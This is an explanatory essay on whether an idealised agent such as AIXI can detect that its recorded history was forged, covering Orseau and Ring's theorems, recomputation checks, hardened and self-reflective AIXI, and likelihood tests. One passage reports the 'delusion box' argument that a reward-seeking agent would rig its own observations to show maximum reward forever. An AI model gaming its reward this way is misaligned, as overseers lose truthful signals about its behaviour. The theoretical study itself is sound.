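# Can an agent trust its own memory? The limits of verifying a recorded history

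## An agent whose memory lies inside its environment

In the theory of rational agents, an agent is anything that chooses its actions based on what it has observed so far. It therefore needs a record of its past, and in any physical system that record has a location, such as a notebook, a disk, or the connections in a brain. Anything that can reach that location can change the record. Someone who consults the record later has to judge whether it matches what happened, often with little evidence except the record itself.

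In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012), Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring asked whether an agent with unlimited computing power could discover, even in principle, that something had erased its true memory and put a plausible one in its place. They considered both accidents, such as amnesia after a car crash, and deliberate tampering, with examples ranging from hypnosis and suggestion to science fiction. Their answer was mostly discouraging. An agent can detect some alterations, but even a perfectly intelligent agent would miss others.

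### The usual model of an agent

In the standard model, the agent takes an action at each step and the environment returns an observation, following a rule that depends on the actions so far. The interaction history is the sequence of these actions and observations. The agent's policy is the rule that determines its next action, or the probability of each action, given its memory state, which is everything it has stored at that moment. The environment is everything outside the agent, including other people and machines.

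In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare an agent separate from its environment to a man, Alexei, playing a video game. Alexei sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He may be unsure which game he is playing, but he never has to wonder whether the game is rearranging his brain.

The best-known agent of this type is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. It is a universal agent, meaning an idealised agent with unlimited computing power that weighs every computable environment, or every environment a computer program could simulate. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) explains it with little formalism. Before it has seen anything, AIXI gives each program a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the program's length in bits. A 10-bit program gets 1/1024 and a 13-bit program gets 1/8192,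 so simpler environments start out more probable. After each step, AIXI runs every program on the actions it has taken so far and discards those whose output disagrees with the observations it has recorded. It then rescales the weights of the remaining programs to get the probability of each possible next observation.

AIXI then uses these probabilities to choose. Part of each observation is a number, the reward, and AIXI wants the largest total reward over its lifetime. For an agent with a fixed lifetime, the value of taking action *a* after history *h* is

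V(h, a) = Σ over o of P(o | h, a) × [ reward in o + max over a′ of V(hao, a′) ]

To calculate the value of an action, AIXI considers each observation *o* that might follow. It adds the reward that *o* brings to the value of the best next action *a′* in the longer history that results, then averages these sums, weighted by probability. The recursion stops at the end of the agent's life. AIXI takes the action with the highest value.

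This procedure is optimal only in the sense that no other agent earns a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with AIXI's own weights (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, *From AGI to ASI*, 2026). A specialist may do much better in a particular environment. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes, for example, that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by a universal agent, although an ordinary self-driving system would do worse than that agent at tasks unrelated to driving.

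AIXI is also incomputable, so nobody can build it, but this makes it useful for studying whether an agent can trust its memory. If an agent with unlimited computation cannot recognise a forgery, then neither can a better algorithm or a faster machine with the same information.

### Where the model assumes a perfect memory

AIXI uses its interaction history throughout its calculation. It feeds its recorded actions to each program and compares the output with its recorded observations, but it never checks whether the record is right. Hutter says openly that AIXI "stores the entire interaction history and has perfect *memory*".

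The assumption goes back to the original construction of AIXI. Hutter's 2000 paper, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, describes agent and environment as two Turing machines, abstract computers that read and write symbols on tapes. They share one tape for actions and one for observations. Each machine also has its own working tape for everything else, and Hutter stipulates that these working tapes are "mutually inaccessible". The model therefore gives AIXI a private memory from the start, so AIXI needs no skill to keep it safe.

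In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's view that the mind is separate from the physical world. AIXI treats its policy as fixed, whatever happens in the environment. Demski and Garrabrant contrast Alexei with Emmy, who, like every known agent, lives inside the world she is trying to affect and is made of the same material as the rest of it.

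AIXI cannot represent the hypothesis that its own record is false, even though it considers every computable world and some of those worlds surely contain memory tampering. Its hypotheses are programs that turn actions into observations, and it tests them against a record that it takes as given. Genewein and colleagues point to a related limitation. Because AIXI is incomputable, it falls outside the class of environments it considers, so it cannot model itself as part of one. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes the consequence for a world that contains a second AIXI, where any guarantee that depends on the true environment being among the candidates no longer holds.

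A false entry can do a good deal of damage to such an agent. Suppose a certain lamp is always dark, but the record lists it as lit on the first day. The program "always dark" is short and correct, but it disagrees with the record, so AIXI discards it. AIXI keeps programs such as "lit on the first day and dark from then on", which are longer and wrong. No number of later dark days will bring the correct program back as long as the false entry stands.

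### Letting the environment write the memory

Orseau and Ring removed the private tape with one small change. Write m(t) for the agent's memory state at the start of step t, and o(t) for what the environment puts out at that step. In their model

m(t+1) = o(t), and m(1) is empty.

At each step, the environment outputs the complete history, including old entries, and this becomes the agent's whole next memory state. In the usual model, the environment supplies one new observation, which the agent adds to a store that only the agent can access.

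An ordinary environment is a special case in this model. It copies the previous memory unchanged and appends one pair, the latest action and the observation that followed. Other environments may drop the last hundred entries, change a single word, or replace the entire history with a new one. The number of entries need not match the number of steps taken.

Nothing else carries over from one step to the next. The agent can think for any length of time within a step, but it outputs only an action, and its intermediate reasoning is lost by the next step unless the environment happens to record it. The agent can therefore influence its future memory only by acting on the environment, which may not respond as needed. At first, Orseau and Ring also assume that the agent is unaware of all this, so it acts as if its memory were true, much as people do with theirs.

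This is a worst case. Most real storage is exposed to only some outside influences, and even a small amount of protected storage makes a considerable difference. Memory in the outside world can also help an agent. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026) proves that certain environments reduce the number of observations an agent needs to represent its history, and reports experiments in which the surroundings serve as external memory for learning agents. For example, a walker who can follow a trail of footprints does not need to remember the route, as long as nobody has altered the trail.

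With the environment in charge of the record, "true" needs a definition. Orseau and Ring give two conditions, which must hold at every step:

- The memory has the right length. At the start of step t it contains t − 1 pairs of actions and observations, one for each step completed.
- Each memory is a prefix of every later one. The record grows by one pair at a time at its end, and the earlier pairs stay as they were.

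Any other history is a forged one, or in their word "counterfeit".

Taken literally, the definition has a small gap. An environment could append a pair that names an action the agent did not take, never change it, and still satisfy both conditions. Also requiring each new pair to name the action the agent actually took would close the gap. A forged history would then be any recorded history that differs from what happened, which is presumably the intended meaning. Observations don't have the same problem, because in this model an observation doesn't exist for the agent until the environment records it.

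The agent lacks the information to check either condition. To check the length, it would need to know how many steps have really passed. To check the prefix condition, it would need to compare its present memory state with an earlier one, but it has only the present one.

### Why more computation does not help

Orseau and Ring note in passing that the agent has only its current memory state and does not even know what time it is. A general argument follows from this that does not depend on AIXI or on any particular kind of intelligence.

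Suppose two possible pasts leave an agent with exactly the same memory state m, but the record is true in one and forged in the other. The agent may apply any test it likes, such as searching for contradictions, computing the probability of every entry, or simulating every possible universe. The test's only inputs are the memory state and the agent's own code, which are the same in both pasts, so the test behaves the same way in both.

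If the test involves chance, let p be the probability that it returns "forged" when run on m. In the honest past, "forged" is a false alarm, so the false-alarm rate is p. In the forged past, "true" is a miss, so the miss rate is 1 − p. The two rates always sum to 1, as they would for a test that ignored the memory and tossed a coin. Extra computing power can change p but not this sum. A deterministic test has p equal to 0 or 1, so it is right about one past and wrong about the other.

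The equality is exact only for pasts that are certain to lead to the same memory state. If chance plays a part, two pasts may lead to the same states only some of the time, and a test can then do better. The lowest possible sum of a test's two error rates is 1 − d, where d is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two pasts give to the same set of memory states. If the pasts never lead to the same memory state, d is 1 and a perfect test exists, while d is 0 if they give every memory state the same probability. Computation can help find the best test, but d depends only on how the memories came about.

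A four-step example shows how little a forger needs. Each day, a robot chooses the left or right corridor and finds the lamp there lit or dark. Its policy is to go left on the first day, and then to repeat its last choice if the record lists the lamp as lit and switch corridors if it lists the lamp as dark. The table shows the memory's contents at the start of each day and what the robot does next.

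| Start of day | Memory in the honest past | Next action | Memory in the forged past | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | empty | left | empty | left |
| 2 | left–lit | left | left–dark | right |
| 3 | left–lit, left–dark | right | left–dark, right–dark | left |
| 4 | left–lit, left–dark, right–lit | right | left–dark, right–dark, left–dark | right |
| 5 | left–lit, left–dark, right–lit, right–lit | right | left–lit, left–dark, right–lit, right–lit | right |

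In the forged past, the environment keeps an accurate record for three days, then replaces it with a false one during the fourth. The robot actually went left, right, left, right, but its memory on the fifth morning lists left, left, right, right. The new record has the correct length, four pairs after four days. It breaks the prefix condition, because the memory of day 4 is not the beginning of the memory of day 5. The robot cannot check this on day 5, because the memory of day 4 no longer exists anywhere it can look.

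Each action in the forged record is also the one the robot's policy would have chosen after the preceding entries. If the forger had written "left–dark, left–dark", the robot could have rejected the record, because it always switches after a dark lamp. If the robot always trusts the record, it is right in the honest past and wrong in the forged one. If it always suspects the record, the reverse is true. A rule that raises the alarm three times in ten has a false-alarm rate of 30% and a miss rate of 70%.

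On the morning of day 4, the robot in the forged past had a true record in its memory. It later lost that knowledge and any sign of ever having had it, but it did not reason badly about what it knew.

Instead of reasoning further, the robot could run an experiment, and in many environments the outcome would distinguish the two pasts. Suppose it goes right on day 5 and the lamp there is dark, when the honest past would have made it lit. But the robot learns the outcome only through its next memory state, which the environment also writes. A forger who can work out what the honest environment would have returned can write "right–lit" and keep the two memories identical for another day. So an experiment helps only if the forger is unable or unwilling to keep up the pretence, and the robot cannot establish that from its memory alone.

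The argument applies only to pairs of pasts that share a memory state, and it does not show that every forged record could also have come from a genuine history. Some records list actions that the agent's policy would never have produced, and an agent can recognise those as forged. The argument also does not apply once the agent can consult something besides its memory, such as storage the environment cannot alter, a reliable clock or an independent witness. Each of these can help the agent distinguish pasts that it could not tell apart before, but the agent then has to rely on that source.

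### Altered memory, altered code and deceived senses

Tampering with an agent's record is easy to confuse with tampering with its senses or its code. Suppose the lamp in the left corridor is dark. If someone fits a filter over the robot's camera that makes the lamp look lit, the robot will record a lit lamp. The record is accurate about what the robot received, and the fault lies in its senses. If the robot records a dark lamp and someone then edits the entry, its memory has been altered. If someone leaves the record alone but rewrites the policy so that the robot now stays in a corridor after finding it dark, its code has changed but its memory is still accurate.

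Orseau and Ring had already worked on the other two cases. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), they gave the agent a "delusion box", a device between the world and the agent's senses that rewrites each observation according to a program the agent supplies. They argued that an agent working for reward would set the box to report the maximum reward for ever. They also argued that agents seeking a fixed goal or accurate predictions would use the box, and that only an agent seeking knowledge would avoid constant use of it, since it learns nothing from observations it has programmed itself. The history of a deluded agent can still be true by the two conditions above, because it lists the observations the agent received, however little they have to do with the world beyond the box.

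The same paper then lets the environment read and write the agent's code. This makes the agent mortal, because the environment can replace that code with a program that no longer pursues the agent's aims. *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* sets that possibility aside to study memory alone, and returns to it only in a closing question. If the environment could also change the code, the agent could no longer check that its past actions were its own, since its earlier self may have followed a different policy.

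The separation between code and memory is a little artificial, as its inventors knew. An agent's actions depend on both, and someone who watched the robot turn right on day 5 could not tell whether its code or its memory was responsible. In the companion paper *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring drop the separation. They first place code and memory together inside the environment, which can modify both, and then let the environment carry out the agent's computations too. The agent is then a pattern in the world like any other, and they compare it to a group of cells in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules.

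Orseau and Ring presented the memory paper at the fifth international conference on artificial general intelligence, held in Oxford in December 2012. They won the award for best idea at that year's meeting, according to *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In the interview, Orseau described the whole line of work as an attempt to stop ignoring complications that robot builders already know about. He said that robots may suffer amnesia after a collision, and that future systems will probably face many attempts to break into their code and memory.

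Wyeth and Hutter grant that the most radical version of the programme, in which the agent is only a collection of bits on the environment's tape, seems to capture all the problems of being part of the world. But they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. Orseau had heard similar complaints and replied that the goal was a framework closer to reality, not one in which theorems are easy to prove.

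The memory paper is less exposed to the objection because it lets the environment rewrite everything the agent remembers, but not the agent's code. The agent therefore still knows its own policy and can work out what it would have done at each point in any record it finds.

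## Checking the recorded actions against the agent's own policy

An agent that still knows its policy can test a record without outside help. For each step, it works out which action it would have chosen given the earlier entries, and compares that with the recorded action. If any action differs, the record is forged.

The check needs only the record and the agent's own code. However, it cannot show that a record is true, and for some policies it detects almost no false records.

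### Recomputing the actions

Take a record of k pairs of actions and observations, a(1) o(1), …, a(k) o(k), and a deterministic policy π, meaning one that always makes the same choice after the same observations. The agent acts before it observes, so its first action depends on nothing, its second depends on o(1), and so on. For each step i, the agent recomputes

a\*(i) = π(o(1), …, o(i − 1))

and compares it with a(i). A record is policy-consistent if the two agree at every step. If they disagree at step i, the agent cannot have chosen a(i) after seeing those observations, so at least one of these entries is false. This is the whole proof of Theorem 1 in the memory paper by Orseau and Ring, which states that some recorded histories are provably forged.

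An agent can use this check to prove that a record is forged, but never to prove that it is true. For any record consistent with the policy, there is an environment where the record is a true account of what happened, and another where a hundred steps of quite different history pass before the same record is written into the agent's memory. The agent ends up with the same memory state in both cases, so no test can distinguish the two pasts. If the agent actually followed the policy it now uses to recompute its actions, a true record can't fail the check, so the check never raises a false alarm.

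A failed check also gives limited information about where the damage is. If the first disagreement comes at step i, the false entry may be the action at step i or any of the i − 1 observations before it. A forger may also have altered several earlier entries in ways that happen to pass the check.

### An example with four observations

Suppose an agent's policy is to take action 1 if it has observed an odd number of ones so far, and action 0 otherwise. It begins with action 0 because it has observed no ones yet. If its observations are 1, 0, 1, 1, its four actions are 0, 1, 1, 0. The table shows what happens when someone alters this record.

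| Record | Observations | Recorded actions | Recomputed actions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True record | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | passes |
| Second observation changed | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | fails |
| Last observation changed | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | passes |
| Second observation changed, actions rewritten to match | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | passes |

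Changing the second observation alone reverses both actions that should follow it, and the check catches the mismatch. Changing the last observation affects no recorded action, so the check misses it. But it does change the agent's next action from 1 to 0, because the altered record contains two ones instead of three. If the agent then takes action 0 and records it, the new action will agree with the false observation in every later check.

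In the last row, the forger has computed the action the agent's policy would choose and recorded it. This works for any change to any observation, so the check does not protect against a forger who knows the policy and can compute it.

A forger who doesn't know the policy has to guess the agent's actions, so a long record is hard to forge only if those actions are hard to predict. If the record has 20 binary actions and the forger picks each one by tossing a coin, it will pass with probability 1/2^20, or about one in a million. Most forgers could do better than that. If a forger can predict each action with 90% accuracy, and the errors are independent, the chance of passing is 0.9^20, or about 12%. With 99% accuracy it is about 82%.

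The odd-or-even policy also suits the check unusually well, because each observation of a one reverses every later action. The recorded actions therefore determine all the observations except the last. If the policy were instead to act 1 whenever any observation so far has been a one, the same observations would give the actions 0, 1, 1, 1. Once a one has appeared, later observations don't affect the actions, so a forger could replace the last three observations with any others without changing the actions.

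Most useful policies ignore much of what the agent observes. A robot that turns at walls will turn whether the wall is red or blue, so its recorded turns do not help it check the colour. The number of possible action sequences also sets a limit. An agent with two possible actions can produce only about a million different sequences of 20 actions, but a camera can produce vastly more sequences of 20 images, so many different image sequences must go with the same actions. An accidental change to the record may still show up if the actions depend on every detail of the earlier images, as a checksum depends on every digit of a file, but few agents have reason to act that way.

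### Building the check into an agent

Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021), in *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning*, turned the comparison into a modification that can be applied to any deterministic agent. They call it the reality check. In their model the agent receives a percept x, consisting of an observation and a reward, before it takes its first action y. If the original agent follows policy π, the modified agent follows

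- π_RC(x(1) y(1) … x(n)) = π(x(1) y(1) … x(n)), if y(i) = π_RC(x(1) y(1) … x(i)) for every i < n
- π_RC(x(1) y(1) … x(n)) = π(x(1)), otherwise.

The modified agent first checks whether it would have taken every action in its history. If so, it behaves like the original agent. If not, it freezes, meaning it repeats its first action for as long as the history contains the mismatch.

The definition refers to itself, but Alexander and colleagues prove that comparing the history with the original policy π gives the same result. They also prove that the agent never freezes on its real history. Its first action follows π because there is nothing yet to check. If all its actions so far follow π, the review succeeds, so its next action does too. By induction, every action follows π. In an ordinary environment, the modified agent therefore takes the same actions and earns the same rewards as the original.

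The reality check comes from Alexander and colleagues' work on extended environments and was not meant to detect damaged memories. These environments can simulate the agent and respond to what it would do in situations that never arise. One such environment runs a copy of the agent on the real history with every reward changed to zero. It gives the real agent +1 if its action matches the copy's and −1 otherwise, so it rewards the agent for ignoring rewards.

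This environment is hard for a learning agent to predict because the rewards depend on a copy that the agent never sees. The reality check makes the environment simpler. Sooner or later, the real agent does something that it would not have done if all its rewards had been zero. From then on, the copy's history contains an action that the copy would never have taken, so the copy freezes. The environment now rewards the agent for repeating its first action and punishes everything else, which is easy to learn.

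Alexander and colleagues measured the effect of the reality check by running seven agents with and without it in 25 extended environments. They also ran each agent in a reversed version of every environment, with all rewards multiplied by −1, so that an agent that ignored its surroundings would score zero. Each run lasted 100,000 steps, with a reward of 1, 0 or −1 at each step, and the researchers repeated the experiment with five sets of random numbers. "Simple" is an agent that takes the first action it has not yet seen punished after the current observation. The Q-learner keeps a table of the rewards it expects from each action, and DQN, A2C and PPO are standard learning methods based on neural networks.

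| Agent | Average score without the check | Average score with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Constant | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Simple | 0.757 | 0.715 |
| Q-learner | 0.540 | 0.572 |
| DQN | 0.517 | 0.607 |
| A2C | 0.615 | 0.637 |
| PPO | 0.070 | 0.333 |

All four standard learning agents improved by much more than the standard errors, which were below 0.01. The gain was small for A2C and large for PPO. The Simple agent did slightly worse, and Alexander and colleagues suggest that it learns too little to benefit from a more predictable environment. They chose the environments for theoretical interest rather than representativeness. They acknowledge that one could design environments that punish freezing, but conjecture that these are more contrived and would count for less in a properly weighted test.

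The altered histories went to simulated copies of the agents, and the agents gained because their copies became easier to predict. Nobody altered the agents' own records, so these scores do not measure how well an agent detects tampering.

Another environment exposes the same blind spot as the four-observation example. The agent wanders through rooms, a quarter of which contain a button. In a room with a button, it earns +1 for pressing it and −1 for not pressing it. In a room without one, the environment runs a copy of the agent as if there were a button, and gives the agent −1 if the copy presses it and +1 if it does not. Always pressing the button averages −0.5 per step, while never pressing it averages +0.5. The four standard learning agents averaged between −0.24 (PPO) and −0.50 (A2C). By definition, the reality check makes no difference here, because the copy's history differs from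 the real one only in its latest observation, and no recorded action depends on that.

The drawback of freezing as a defence of memory is that anyone who can change one recorded action can stop the agent from doing anything useful. The agent is guaranteed never to freeze on its real history, but that guarantee doesn't help once someone has changed the record.

The practical version of the check would also need changes for an agent that learns. Such an agent's policy includes its learning rule and initial state, so recomputing an old action means repeating all its learning up to that point. To avoid starting again at every step, the program by Alexander and colleagues checks each new piece of training data as it arrives, then trains the underlying agent on it. If it finds a mismatch, it switches permanently to repeating the first action. This works when false data arrive through the normal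 channel, but the program does not recheck data it has already accepted. To detect later changes to stored entries, an agent would have to repeat the calculation from the beginning of the record.

### Recomputing the past instead of storing it

The argument so far assumes that an agent always carries out the action it chooses, but in a physical agent something may interfere. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) gives the example of a robot cleaning up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its computer and makes it misbehave. A true record of what the robot did would then contain actions that its policy did not choose, and the robot would wrongly conclude from the recomputation check that the record was forged.

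The usual definition of AIXI handles this case badly. One natural extension has AIXI continue as well as it can from wherever the recorded actions have left it, as if someone else had chosen them. It would learn nothing about the radiation from those actions. As Wyeth notes, it would keep going back into the dangerous room, each time planning to behave properly.

Cole Wyeth, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, worked with Hutter on an alternative that Wyeth now calls "hardened AIXI". This agent ignores its recorded actions. At every step, it starts from the first percept, recomputes the action it would have chosen at each point, and reasons from a history that combines these actions with the stored percepts. This multiplies the running time of an approximation by roughly the number of steps so far.

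Suppose radiation in one room swaps left and right. The agent chooses left and then sees the right-hand corridor. Hardened AIXI works out that it chose left, so it can learn that choosing left there leads to the right-hand corridor. To reach the left-hand corridor next time, it chooses right.

Wyeth proves a general result of this kind. Let μ be an environment, and let f be a rule that gives the probability of each executed action, given the intended action and what has happened so far. Let μ_f be a second environment with the interference built in, which takes the agent's intended action, applies f to it, and then responds as μ would. For every sequence of percepts e,

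P(e | hardened AIXI in μ, with f interfering) = P(e | AIXI in μ_f, with no interference)

The proof starts from the fact that both agents compute the same intended actions for any given sequence of percepts. In both cases, f turns these into executed actions with the same probabilities, and μ responds to the executed actions. Summing over all possible executed actions therefore gives the same total in both cases.

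Since rewards are part of the percepts, both agents also expect the same total reward. The interference has become an ordinary rule of the environment, which AIXI can learn from experience if the rule is computable.

All of this relies on the stored percepts being correct. Changes to the recorded actions do no harm because the agent never uses them, but this also means it has nothing to compare its recomputed actions with. If an agent with the odd-or-even policy worked this way, changing its second observation would make it recompute its actions as 0, 1, 0, 1, and it would never notice that it actually did 0, 1, 1, 0. It would count four ones instead of three and take the wrong action next, whereas the ordinary check would have found the forgery.

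The agent's percepts can include some evidence of the actions it executed, for example from a camera pointed at its own wheels. A changed observation might then produce a visible conflict between what the agent meant to do and what the camera recorded. But hardened AIXI can explain such a conflict only as interference with its actions. It would conclude that radiation had turned the wheels, even if someone had edited an old image.

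Wyeth also raises a difficulty for agents that can only approximate AIXI. With more computing power, such an agent may find better actions than the ones it chose in the past. When it recomputes its history, it might then attribute its earlier mistakes to interference. In some versions, it might even conclude that acquiring more computing power prevents interference, although Wyeth has not been able to prove this.

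### An agent that predicts its own actions

Wyeth's later proposal, self-reflective AIXI, keeps the recorded actions and treats them as evidence. Ordinary AIXI predicts its percepts and plans its actions, while self-reflective AIXI predicts percepts and actions with a single probability distribution. At each step it chooses the action with the highest expected reward, assuming that it will later act as it predicts. It can therefore learn from experience that it tends to misbehave in certain rooms, and avoid them.

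The proposal builds on Self-AIXI, which Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues introduced in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*. Self-AIXI is uncertain about both its own policy and its environment, and plans only one step ahead. Wyeth combines Self-AIXI with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about the behaviour of programs that can consult the same oracle. The oracle lets the agent include itself among the possibilities it considers, which AIXI cannot do.

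Without the oracle, predicting actions and percepts together can go wrong. Wyeth and Hutter consider an environment that repeats each action back to the agent as its next percept. They prove that, for some sequences of actions, a universal predictor never settles on this simple rule. These sequences are incomputable, and it is unknown whether the agent's own choices would ever produce one.

Self-reflective AIXI handles interference differently from hardened AIXI. If something always swaps left and right, self-reflective AIXI still chooses the one it wants instead of learning to choose the opposite. Wyeth regards this as a reasonable answer for a theory about which action is best when the agent is in control. Self-reflective AIXI also has no equivalent of a proof of forgery, because it never gives a finite history zero probability. An action it would not have chosen is therefore surprising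 but not impossible. False observations mislead it as they mislead AIXI, because it bases its predictions on the recorded history.

Wyeth hoped to show that such an agent would behave almost optimally if it trusted itself enough. Roughly, the theorem states that for any margin ε there is a δ above zero with the following property. In a deterministic environment, the agent comes within ε of the best possible expected reward if it gives a weight of at least 1 − δ to the true environment combined with its own continued use of the same decision rule. In an added note, Wyeth writes that the theorem is "currently broken". The proof assumes that the agent does not underestimate the value of actions it is not going to take, and this may be false.

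One of Wyeth's examples shows how the problem can arise. An agent on an island wants to reach another island and is an excellent swimmer, but after jumping into the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose the agent is almost certain that it will stay. Its trusted picture of itself contains no prediction about what it would do after jumping, because in that picture it never jumps. Its prediction comes entirely from the small weight it gives to other possibilities, and in those it may drown. It therefore stays on the island, as it expected to.

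Wyeth doubts that the theorem is true as stated but thinks a different kind of oracle might repair it. The error does not affect the definition of the agent. In *New Paper on Reflective Oracles & Grain of Truth Problem* (2025), Wyeth reports that the oracle results behind that definition now appear in a longer paper written with Hutter, Jan Leike and Jessica Taylor.

### Altered code and fixed routines

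The recomputation check is only as reliable as the agent's current code. If the environment can change that code, it can make a false record pass and a true one fail.

Suppose someone replaces the odd-or-even policy with the rule "act 1 if you have observed one or two ones so far, and 0 otherwise". The record in which only the second observation was changed has observations 1, 1, 1, 1 and actions 0, 1, 1, 0. It failed the check under the original policy, but the agent now accepts it because the new rule also gives 0, 1, 1, 0. When the agent checks the true record, with observations 1, 0, 1, 1, it computes 0, 1, 1, 1 and finds that the last action does not match, which looks like proof that the true record is forged.

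Improving a robot's software can cause this kind of false alarm even without an attacker, because the new version may make different choices from the ones the old version really made. To check the older part of its record, the robot needs a copy of the old software and the date of the change. Both have to be stored, so the robot has to trust that storage too.

The check also fails when the policy doesn't depend on observations. An agent that always acts 1 will reject any record with a 0 among its actions, but it will accept any observations. A robot that follows a fixed route, however complicated, will also accept any observations. Its actions may be hard for a stranger to guess, which makes it harder to invent a whole record, but anyone can change the observations in an existing record without touching the actions.

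### Random policies and the likelihood test

Some agents choose their actions partly at random, so they may act differently each time they run in the same environment. Such an agent cannot recompute its past choices. It can reject a record outright only if the record contains an action to which its policy gives zero probability.

It can still ask how likely the recorded actions are. Write h(i) for the recorded entries before step i, and π(a | h) for the probability that the policy chooses action a after history h. If the observations are true, the probability that the agent chose all the recorded actions is

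π(a(1) | h(1)) × π(a(2) | h(2)) × … × π(a(k) | h(k))

This number is small for almost any long record, true or false, so it means little alone. The agent has to compare it with the probability that a forger would have written the same actions. If the forger writes action a after history h with probability q(a | h), the comparison is the likelihood ratio

R = product over i of π(a(i) | h(i)) / q(a(i) | h(i))

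A larger ratio R is stronger evidence that the record is true rather than forged. The agent rejects any record whose R is below a threshold it sets. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test with the same false-alarm rate catches more of this forger's records.

Suppose the agent takes the action given by the odd-or-even rule with probability 0.9 and the other action with probability 0.1, and a forger picks each action by tossing a coin. Each action that follows the rule multiplies R by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and each action that breaks it multiplies R by 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. R therefore depends only on how many actions follow the rule. In a record of 20 actions, an average of 18 follow the rule if the record is genuine and 10 if it is forged. If the agent rejects records in which fewer than 15 actions follow the rule, it wrongly rejects about 1.1% of genuine records and wrongly accepts about 2.1%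 of forged ones. For the deterministic policy, these rates were zero and about one in a million.

The test depends on a guess about the forger. A cautious forger might write only the most probable actions, so that all 20 follow the rule and the record easily passes the test above. A genuine record has about a 12% chance of looking the same. With 200 actions, however, a genuine record would have less than one chance in a billion of never departing from the rule, so an agent that considered this kind of forger would reject a record of that length with no departures.

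A forger who can sample from the policy avoids both mistakes. The forger chooses any false observations and, at each step, draws an action from π(a | h), where h is the forged record so far. Then q equals π at every step, so R is 1 for every record the forger could produce. For any given observations, the forged actions have the same probabilities as genuine ones. A test of whether the actions fit those observations will therefore flag forged and genuine records equally often, however long the record is and however much computing power is available. The observations may still look implausible, but the agent would need to know something about the environment to judge that.

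If the agent saved the random numbers, it could again recompute its actions exactly. Alexander and colleagues suggest something similar for simulated copies of an agent, which could share a list of pre-generated random numbers so that copies with the same training act alike. To protect a record, the agent would have to keep its list in trusted memory that the environment also cannot read, since a forger who knew the numbers could calculate the actions too. Even a secret list may not be enough if the environment controls the rest of the agent's memory, because it can give the agent a forged history, wait for it to act, and copy the action into the record.

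## Forged histories that pass the check, and what a trusted clock adds

A forger who cannot predict an agent's actions can give the agent a false record and copy the actions it takes in response. Orseau and Ring use this in Theorem 2 to construct a procedure that an environment can repeat forever against any policy without failing the recomputation check.

An agent with a trusted clock can detect the procedure because the forged record is too short. To make the record long enough, the environment has to add actions that the agent never took. Whether it can get them right depends on the kind of agent and on the environment's computing power.

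### Cutting the record back

The environment in the proof repeats three steps. N is a constant above 2, and it is simplest to make it even.

1. Record N steps honestly, so that the record grows from k entries to k + N.
2. Delete the last N/2 entries.
3. Change the observation in the last remaining entry.

With N = 10, each round takes ten steps and adds five entries. After 1,000 steps, the environment has altered the record about 100 times. About 500 entries survive, and the record has no trace of the other 500 steps. About 100 of the surviving entries contain a different observation from the one the agent received.

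The next table shows two rounds with N = 4 for an agent that follows the odd-or-even policy (act 1 after an odd number of ones, otherwise 0).

| Steps so far | Observations in the record | Actions in the record | Latest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | four honest entries |
| 4 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | two entries deleted, last observation changed from 0 to 1 |
| 8 | 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 | four more honest entries |
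| 8 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | two entries deleted, last observation changed from 1 to 0 |

Every record in the table is policy-consistent, and this would hold for any other policy. The agent really chose each new action with the preceding entries in its memory. Deleting the end of a policy-consistent record leaves a policy-consistent record. No recorded action depends on the last observation, so changing it also keeps the record policy-consistent.

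Orseau and Ring's procedure rules out a theorem that would protect any agent whose behaviour is complex enough and whose record is long enough, because the environment never has to predict anything. The procedure works even if no program can compute the policy. It also works against an agent that acts at random, as long as the environment makes its cuts on a fixed schedule. The surviving actions then have exactly the probabilities that the policy gives them, so the likelihood test cannot detect the forgery either.

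The theorem gives the number of alterations after t steps as O(t), which normally means only an upper bound. The construction produces about t/N alterations, so the number grows in proportion to time.

### What the environment learns by resetting the agent

Orseau and Ring also conclude that the environment may get more information from the agent than the agent can detect. In the example with N = 10, the environment has received 1,000 actions, but the agent's record lists only 500.

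The environment can also see how the agent responds to two different observations at the same point. In the table, the agent's third action was 1 after the observations 1, 0. When the environment took the agent back and changed the second observation, the third action was 0. An ordinary environment could see only one of these responses, because the agent would remember the original observation.

Cryptographers have studied the same danger. In a zero-knowledge proof, a prover convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Canetti, Goldreich and colleagues (2000), in *Resettable zero-knowledge (extended abstract)*, considered a verifier who can repeatedly reset the prover to its initial state and make it reuse the same random numbers. Such a verifier could trivially break all the zero-knowledge proofs known at the time.

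In one common design, for example, the prover has a secret number x, picks a random number r, and answers the verifier's challenge c with s = r + cx, using arithmetic modulo a large prime. A single answer does not reveal x, because r hides it. But if the verifier resets the prover so that it reuses r, and sends a different challenge c′, the two answers differ by (c − c′)x, and the verifier can divide by c − c′ to get x.

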